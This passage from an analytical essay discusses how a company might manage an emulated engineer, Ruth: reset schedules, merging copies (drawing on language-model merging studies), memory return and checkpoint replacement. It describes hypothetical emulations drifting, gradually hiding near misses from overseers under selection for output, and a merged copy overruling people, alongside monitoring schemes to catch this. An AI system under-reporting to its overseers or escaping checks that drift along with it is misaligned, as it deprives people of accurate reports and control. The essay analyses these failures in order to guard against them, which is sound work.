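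An institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing. The paper describes how an institution that feared drift above all might refuse to study unnecessary technologies or philosophical ideas, and might stop everyone else from studying them if it had the power. In the extreme case, it would halt all technical and social change so that it never faced a question its founders hadn't considered. Such an institution could keep even incoherent values, because nobody would be allowed to examine them closely enough to notice the incoherence.

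Karnofsky imagines a whole community of emulations living in a virtual world. Whoever controls the software could program it to return everything, including the people, to an earlier state whenever a particular thing changed, such as who holds power or which religion most people follow. He calls this disturbing because it could keep an authoritarian government in place for a very long time. People outside could still alter or destroy the server, but it might be light years from anyone who cared.

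When the grid company resets Ruth, Omar and the repair crews still remember her. In Karnofsky's community, the reset also resets the witnesses, along with their diaries and newspapers. The citizens could vote a ruler out a thousand times, and each time would seem to them like the first attempt. The program would reset them whether they had changed their minds because a demagogue deceived them or because they realised that their ruler was a murderer.

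Karnofsky notes that the same machinery could also protect people, by stopping any dictator from gaining power or by guaranteeing certain basic rights. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise suggests that it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. That seems sensible for rules against torture but is riskier for a full set of opinions. A judge saved in 1800 might have been honest, learned and kind, yet seen nothing wrong with denying women the vote. Regular resets would have preserved that opinion along with his honesty.

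For Ruth, the equivalent of an endorsed source of change would be a procedure for challenging the emergency plan. She could take her objection to an outside regulator, who would hear from her and from a fresh Ruth and could change the plan for both. The company could then reset her without losing what she had understood about Eastfield. This would work only for objections she could put into words, and only if the company had to pass them on.

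### How long a run should last

If the company can't reliably recognise drift, it can reset Ruth on a timetable and accept that it will sometimes lose a good engineer. A simple model, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how the length of a run depends on what is at stake.

Suppose a fully experienced Ruth produces one unit of work a day. On day *t* of a run, she produces 1 − 0.6*e*^(−*t*/30), so she begins at 0.4 units and reaches about 0.78 after a month and 0.97 after three. Each day there is a chance *h* = 0.001 that she drifts. Nobody notices until the next reset, and every day that she works in that condition costs the company *L* units. The chance that she has drifted by day *t* is then roughly *ht*. If each run lasts *T* days, her average value per day is

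1 − (18/*T*)(1 − *e*^(−*T*/30)) − *LhT*/2.

The first two terms give her average output, which rises with longer runs because she spends a smaller share of her time as a beginner. The last term is the average loss from drift, which also rises.

| Daily cost of drift, *L* | Best length of run | Average output per day | Average value after the cost of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 190 days | 0.90 | 0.81 |
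| 5 | About 70 days | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 10 | About 33 days | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 15 | About 13 days | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 20 or more | As short as possible | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With *L* at 10, her daily value, allowing for the chance that she has drifted, peaks after about three weeks. The company should keep her until that value falls back to the average for the whole run, after about 33 days. The company loses little if it resets her too early or too late, since runs of 20 days average 0.46 and runs of 60 days average 0.44.

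The best run length falls to zero when *L* times *h* reaches 0.02. Ruth's output grows fastest at the start of a run, by 0.02 units a day. If the expected loss from drift grows by more than that, each day of the run is worse than the one before. For a worker who can black out a city, *L* might be 1,000. Longer runs would then make sense only if she drifted less than once in 50,000 days, or about 137 years.

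Engineers already make similar calculations for software that develops faults when it runs for a long time. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018) describes the usual remedy of periodically restarting the program in a clean state or from a recent checkpoint. *Optimizing System Quality of Service through Rejuvenation for Long-Running Applications* (2018) derives the restart period that keeps a system reliable for longest. But an ordinary program doesn't get better at its job while it runs, so it loses little beyond the time it is interrupted, whereas Ruth also loses the experience she has gained since the saved state.

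The model assumes that drift is equally likely on every day. If values and skills are entangled, most of the risk may come while she is learning fastest. Suppose the daily chance of drift starts at 0.001 and fades at the same rate as her learning, which gives her about a 3% chance of ever drifting. With *L* at 10, her expected value then climbs steadily from 0.4 towards 0.7, so the company should never reset her. With *L* above 20, it should still reset her as often as it can. An interval in between is never best, because each reset returns her to the period when she learns fastest and is most likely to drift. The 33-day interval from the table would therefore be a mistake in either case.

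The model also leaves out the faults in the checkpoint, which a longer run might correct, and the growing amount that each new Ruth has to catch up on. Good handover notes would raise her first-day output and reduce the output lost by keeping runs short. Drift may come gradually, and the model doesn't count any benefit to the company from changes in her values that improve her. It also leaves out what Ruth herself loses in a reset.

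Finally, it assumes that nobody looks for drift between resets. Suppose the company had a test that always detected drift and never flagged learning as drift. If the company tested her every ten days and reset her only when she failed, her average value with *L* at 10 would be about 0.93, roughly twice her average under the best timetable. A test that missed half the cases each time would still give about 0.83. With *L* at 1,000, the company would have to use the perfect test about every five hours to keep the average loss from drift below a tenth of a unit per day.

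## Forking, merging and replacing the checkpoint

Besides resetting Ruth or letting her run, the company could try to keep what she learned during a run and discard the drift. Suppose it forks Monday's Ruth, and one copy spends six months on wind farms and the other on hospital supplies. The company now has three saved Ruths, which it can combine in several ways.

The company can *merge* the two experienced copies into a single Ruth who has what both learned. In a *memory return*, it keeps the original Ruth and gives her selected memories from the copies, such as the day one of them nearly approved a dangerous setting. It can also *replace the checkpoint* by testing one of the copies and starting all later runs from her, which loses what the other learned.

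If the company adopts the wind-farm Ruth, it will be using a mind it has watched at work for six months. Nobody has seen how a merged Ruth behaves, or how the original Ruth behaves with a copy's memories.

### Why files merge easily

Programmers routinely use a three-way merge to combine separately edited copies of a file. Suppose a settings file covers two relays that protect the same power line. The main relay waits 0.2 seconds before it cuts the power, and a backup waits 0.5 seconds in case the main one fails. Two engineers edit separate copies of the file. A merging program compares both copies with the original, line by line. If only one engineer changed a line, the program keeps the change. If both changed it to different values, the program stops so that a person can decide.

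A merge can go wrong even when two engineers change different lines. Suppose one raises the main relay's delay to 0.4 seconds, and the other lowers the backup's to 0.3. Each engineer's file is safe on its own, because the backup still waits longer than the main relay. The program combines the files without a warning because the changes are on different lines. In the merged file, the backup cuts the power before the main relay can act, and backup relays usually cut off a larger area.

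### Why brains don't

Merging two copies of a brain is harder than merging two settings files, where each value has its own line, because learning slightly alters many connections and each connection contributes to many skills. Suppose, to simplify, that one connection in Ruth's brain determines how strongly she reacts to a brief dip in voltage, and that its strength on Monday is 0.5. The wind-farm Ruth learns that dips are normal, and the strength falls to 0.1. The hospital Ruth learns that a dip can be the first sign of a failing supply, and it rises to 0.9. Averaging the two gives 0.5, so the merged Ruth reacts exactly as she did on Monday and has lost both lessons. Asking a person to choose one of the values wouldn't help, because Ruth should ignore dips at wind farms and act on them at hospitals, which would take connections that neither copy has.

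Averaging the connection strengths of two minds can destroy a skill that both share. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row, and each multiplies it by the connection's strength. One mind has strengths of 1 and 1, and the other has −1 and −1. Both pass the signal on unchanged, so they behave identically. The merged mind has strengths of 0 and 0, so it blocks the signal.

Averaging is less likely to cause this problem for copies of Ruth than for strangers. If both copies start with two connection strengths of 0.5 and need their product to be 1, the smallest change for each is to raise both strengths to 1, and averaging the copies then does no harm. Two strangers with the same skill may have learned it in different ways, and their brains don't have matching neurons to average.

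In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that anyone could easily merge specialised copies. Researchers have since begun merging large language models, and their results are the closest thing to a test of his objection.

### What happens when researchers merge artificial networks

Networks are much easier to merge when they share a starting point. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, explain that researchers can average versions of a network from the same course of training with almost no loss. To merge networks that started separately, they first have to work out which neurons in one correspond to which in the other. Ruth's copies all start from Monday's state, so they would be the easier kind to merge.

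But merges often fail in the favourable case too. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of one language model, each on a different language task. They subtracted the original model's connection strengths from each copy's, averaged the eight sets of changes, and added the average to the original. The table gives some of their results for a medium-sized model.

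| Task | Specialist's accuracy | Merged model's accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | 96.0% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 89.9% | 88.1% | 2.0% |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 86.1% | 82.5% | 4.2% |
| Whether two news sentences mean the same | 88.0% | 74.0% | 15.9% |
| Whether two questions ask the same thing | 88.0% | 63.2% | 28.2% |
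| What a pronoun refers to | 78.9% | 19.7% | 75.0% |

The pronoun test has two possible answers, so the merged model did worse than guessing. The average loss across all eight tasks was about 17%, which largely hides the collapse of one skill. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight specialists based on another model. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected skill lost more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of its specialists' performance.

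Cao and colleagues found that differences in how the specialists' internal activity represented the same material predicted which merges would fail much better than conflicts like the one in the voltage example. Those conflicts, in which specialists had changed the same connections in opposite directions, barely predicted failure. The company could therefore show the wind-farm Ruth and the hospital Ruth the same scenes and compare their brain activity before trying to merge them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends a check of this kind. It also describes a study in which the signs of a good match varied from one merging method to another, so the company might need a new check whenever it changed its method.

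Cao and colleagues gave each specialist a clearly separate task. Hitit and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary workforce, whose members have overlapping and sometimes conflicting experience. For each of four language models, they collected twelve specialised versions published by others, merged random selections of them, and ran sixteen standard tests on the results. The simplest method, adding all the changes together, was the only one that reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1%.

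One of the more elaborate methods settles conflicts by majority, though it hardly improved on the original. It discards the small changes, then finds the direction in which most versions changed each connection and ignores any version that went the other way. If the company merged twelve Ruths like this, it might remove the influence of one who had become careless, or equally that of the only one who had seen a flood.

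Simple averaging has a similar weakness. Suppose a hundred copies of Ruth each drift by the same small amount in a random direction, and the company averages their changes. The random drift shrinks to about a tenth of one copy's, but a lesson that only one copy learned shrinks to a hundredth of its strength. If the company adds the changes instead, the lesson keeps its full strength, but the random drift grows to about ten times that of a single copy. Averaging does not reduce drift that all hundred share, perhaps because the same dull work has made them careless, and adding makes it a hundred times as large.

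*Learning Not To Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent conflicts before the merge by training each specialist further, so that it keeps its skill in its own field but answers like the original model on everything else. In language models, this beat the best existing methods by up to 2.9%. The method might also appeal to the company because a wind-farm Ruth who behaves like Monday's Ruth everywhere except at wind farms has less room to drift. But it would confine her good habits too, such as checking old drawings, which she learned to do at a wind farm and also needs to do at hospitals.

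The networks in these experiments had fixed layouts, so each connection in one copy had a counterpart in the others. Living brains grow and lose connections as they learn, and after six months the two Ruths' files might not even list the same connections. The researchers measured performance on tests, which doesn't show whether a merged network keeps its specialists' restraint.

### Joining minds while they run

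*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a way to join two minds without averaging them. The halves of a human brain communicate through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. If surgeons cut these fibres, the patient seems to have two minds, each with its own knowledge and preferences. Sotala and Valpola reason that the reverse should also work, so millions of links between two brains would produce one mind with access to the knowledge of both. If Albert and Bob are emulations on the same computer, linking a neuron in Albert's brain to one in Bob's may be no different from linking two of Albert's own.

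Their example of the benefit is an economist who joins with a physicist. The two might notice a connection between their fields that neither could have noticed alone, because neither knew which parts of their own knowledge the other needed. Ruth's copies have the same problem when they write handover notes, since the wind-farm Ruth doesn't know which of her experiences would help at a hospital.

The links would be useless at first, because each brain has to learn what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for a brain and an artificial extension of it. Copies of one person might learn faster. But a joined Ruth would need about as much computing as two Ruths. If the company cut the links, she would probably become two engineers again, each without access to the other's knowledge. Sotala and Valpola say they skip most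 of the technical details, so their proposal shows at most that joining minds is possible in principle.

They also point out that merging could increase trust, since two minds that share every thought can't hide their motives from each other. But each mind must first give the other access to itself, and an enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw specifically so that a rival group would merge with it. If the company merged only its own Ruths, it wouldn't need to worry about enemies, but one of the Ruths might have drifted.

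Merging could also change what honest minds want. In one of Sotala and Valpola's examples, two minds merge to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola add that even minds with the same core preferences might develop entirely new and unpredictable ones after merging. The wind-farm Ruth may have learned to tolerate small risks because the grid can usually absorb them, while the hospital Ruth has learned to overrule anyone who puts a patient in danger. Each attitude may be reasonable in its place, but a merged Ruth who takes small risks and overrules people who object would be worse than either original.

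Promises raise a similar difficulty. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind would have to honour both its predecessors' contracts. Suppose one Ruth has promised a repair crew she would keep a line switched off until they phone, and the other has promised a hospital she would restore the same line by noon. The merged Ruth remembers both promises, so she at least knows they conflict.

### Returning a copy's memories

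In David Brin's novel *Kiln People* (2002), people make clay copies of themselves, called dittos, that last about a day. A ditto starts with all its owner's memories. In the evening, it can return its own memories to the owner, who then remembers both days.

If task copies of Ruth could do this, much of what a reset destroys would survive. The original Ruth would remember the contractor who finishes late, the colleague who helped her and what a copy had promised, and a reprimand to the copy would affect her too. The copy might also fear deletion less, because a descendant would remember her day. In the opening chapter of *Kiln People*, reprinted on Worlds Without End's page for the book, a green ditto belonging to the detective Albert Morris is badly hurt and an hour or two from expiring. He struggles to get home with his evidence, which will otherwise be lost when he expires. He tells himself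 that "I" will enjoy breakfast again, then thinks, "But that won't be me. Not exactly," and still keeps trying to get home.

But the owner can refuse the memories. Brin's narrator says that most people do if they suspect the ditto had a bad time. If Ruth could refuse too, she would learn mainly from her copies' good days. Suppose a hundred copies each silence an alarm, and five of them cause an accident. If she accepts only the pleasant memories, she will remember silencing the alarm 95 times and no accidents. The company could require her to accept every copy's memories, but then she would also take in whatever changed a copy for the worse.

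The copy can also refuse. According to TV Tropes, copies made by a distracted or emotional owner tend to deviate from the original, and some consider themselves new people. One of Albert's green dittos abandons his chores and declares his independence. He would be the ditto least likely to return and the one whose memories would be most likely to change Albert. By the end of the novel, Albert's mind has left his body, and he and the green agree to load the green's memories into the body, which wakes up with the green's personality.

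Sotala and Valpola hope that people could copy memories and skills without all the preferences that come with them, though they leave open how far this is possible. The wind-farm Ruth's memory of trusting an outdated drawing shows why it is difficult. If the company gives the original Ruth only the facts, she learns no more than she could from an incident report. If it also gives her the alarm that the wind-farm Ruth felt on seeing the mistake, she will probably check drawings more carefully, but only because the memory has changed what she cares about. The company would have to decide which feelings to copy, and it would again need to distinguish learning from drift.

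Returning all the copies' memories would also age her quickly. If a hundred copies worked every day and returned their memories each evening, she would acquire a century of memories in a year. Nobody knows whether remembered years wear out a mind as lived ones might. If they do, she would reach the age at which Emma's performance collapses in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, and by Hanson's estimate she would be ready to retire within a few years.

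### A mind without a record

A merged Ruth is a state that no run has reached. Her two predecessors may each have a thousand clean runs, but those runs show how other minds behaved. The relay settings became dangerous when a program combined two safe files, and merging two trustworthy engineers could likewise produce an untrustworthy one. If skills and values share connections, the company can't avoid this risk by merging only the skills.

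The company would have to test combinations of abilities as well as each ability separately. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* recommends testing merged networks on tasks that require several skills together. For Ruth, one such task might be responding to a storm that damages a wind farm while a hospital depends on it. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of specialists merged. Ten specialists give 45 pairs of specialities and 120 groups of three.

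The original Ruth is also untested after a memory return, though the company can limit the uncertainty by returning one memory at a time and watching for changes.

### Replacing the checkpoint step by step

The company could avoid building a mind that nobody has observed by promoting one that already exists. The saves after study that Shulman suggested are the simplest version of this. With more at stake, the company might proceed as follows:

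1. It saves the wind-farm Ruth after her six months as a candidate, and leaves Monday's checkpoint untouched.
2. It starts copies of both and gives them the same 1,000 situations. It also compares Monday's Ruth with a second copy of herself, since even identical copies may act differently if small details of their surroundings differ.
3. Engineers read the cases in which the candidate and Monday's Ruth disagreed. If there are 70, and Monday's Ruth disagreed with her own copy in 25, the candidate's experience probably accounts for most of the rest.
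4. The company tests the candidate on new situations that played no part in choosing her, including some in which honesty would cost her something.
5. It adopts her for low-risk work first, and keeps Monday's Ruth for later comparisons.

The comparison saves labour because the engineers need to study only 70 cases closely. However, like any comparison with the checkpoint, it misses faults that both Ruths share.

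How much of the old record the new Ruth inherits depends on how much the company assumes her six months changed her. Suppose it wants to be confident that she will fail seriously in no more than 0.1% of runs in each kind of work. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes 3,000 clean runs in each, and Monday's Ruth has that many in three. Most of the new Ruth's memories and habits are the same, so the company could reasonably give her partial credit for those runs, with less credit where her experience is more likely to have changed her. A strict view would give her none, because she might fail precisely where she has changed. The percentages in this table are invented.

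| Kind of work | Clean runs by Monday's Ruth | Credit given | Runs carried over | New clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking standard designs | 3,000 | 90% | 2,700 | 300 |
| Handling ordinary faults | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Reporting near misses when it is awkward | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 2,400 |
| Protecting wind farms | 0 | None | 0 | 3,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | | 4,800 | 7,200 |

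The candidate gets credit for a little over half of the old record and has to complete 7,200 clean runs herself. If each run lasts an hour, 300 copies at human speed could complete them in a day. A merged Ruth would deserve much less credit, since the merge might have damaged even her handling of standard designs. With no credit, she would need 12,000 clean runs.

Evidence about long runs takes longer to replace. If the company has watched Monday's Ruth through twenty six-month runs, it knows something about how she tends to change. To learn as much about the candidate, it would need twenty more six-month runs. At 100 times human speed, each would take less than two days, but only in a simulated control room, because real storms and repairs don't speed up.

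The company could recover what the hospital branch learned by teaching the wind-farm Ruth about hospitals next, so that her own brain fits the new lessons around the old ones. At six months each, ten specialities would take her five years. Shulman suggests that operators could shorten this by trying many teaching methods on copies, since some may also work on other emulations. If one copy learned hospital supplies in two months from a particular set of exercises, the company could give the wind-farm Ruth those exercises. She would learn the skill without anyone editing her connections. But five years, or even two, would give her far more time to drift than weekly resets would.

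### Many small approvals

Suppose the company keeps replacing the checkpoint every month, always with the branch of Ruth that finished the most work. Reporting a near miss takes time, so a branch that reports slightly fewer will finish slightly more work. If Monday's Ruth reports every near miss and each new Ruth reports 2% fewer than the one before, then after *n* replacements she reports a fraction 0.98ⁿ of them.

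The company isn't careless. Before each replacement, it stages fifty near misses for the candidate and compares her with the Ruth she would replace.

| Replacements | Share of near misses reported | Expected number missed out of 50 | Increase over the previous Ruth | Increase over Monday's Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 78% | 11 | Less than 1 | 11 |
| 36 | 48% | 26 | Less than 1 | 26 |
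| 60 | 30% | 35 | Less than 1 | 35 |

The first candidate has a 36% chance of reporting all fifty near misses. If she misses one, the company may reasonably attribute it to chance. Each later candidate is almost indistinguishable from the one before, so the company could approve all sixty and end up with an engineer who hides most near misses. If it had also compared the twelfth candidate with Monday's Ruth, the difference would have been obvious. Making that comparison possible is the main reason to keep the old checkpoint, even if the company doesn't intend to use it for work again.

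The comparison with Monday's Ruth works best on cases where six months of experience shouldn't change the answer, such as whether to report an event that could have killed someone. The company also needs judges whose standards don't change. If each Ruth helped grade her successor, the sixtieth candidate's examiner would overlook about 70% of near misses.

If the company kept every checkpoint, it could also find where a sudden change began. Suppose the sixtieth Ruth accepts bribes and Monday's Ruth doesn't. The company tests the thirtieth. If she refuses, it tests the forty-fifth, and so on, halving the range each time. Six tests are enough to find the replacement that introduced the fault, and the company can restart from the Ruth before it. This wouldn't help with the decline in reporting near misses, because no single replacement did much harm. To recover an engineer who reports at least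 90% of them, the company would have to return to the fifth replacement and lose 55 months of learning.

Shulman warns that competition could push the owners of emulations to adopt changes that raise output at some risk to the emulations' sanity or values, and that over time this could produce a population earlier generations would have found worthless. A grid company that rejected a faster version of its emulation Ruth because she reported fewer near misses than the original might lose contracts to a rival that never made the comparison. A regulator could ease that pressure by requiring every company to keep its original checkpoints and publish how later versions compare with them.
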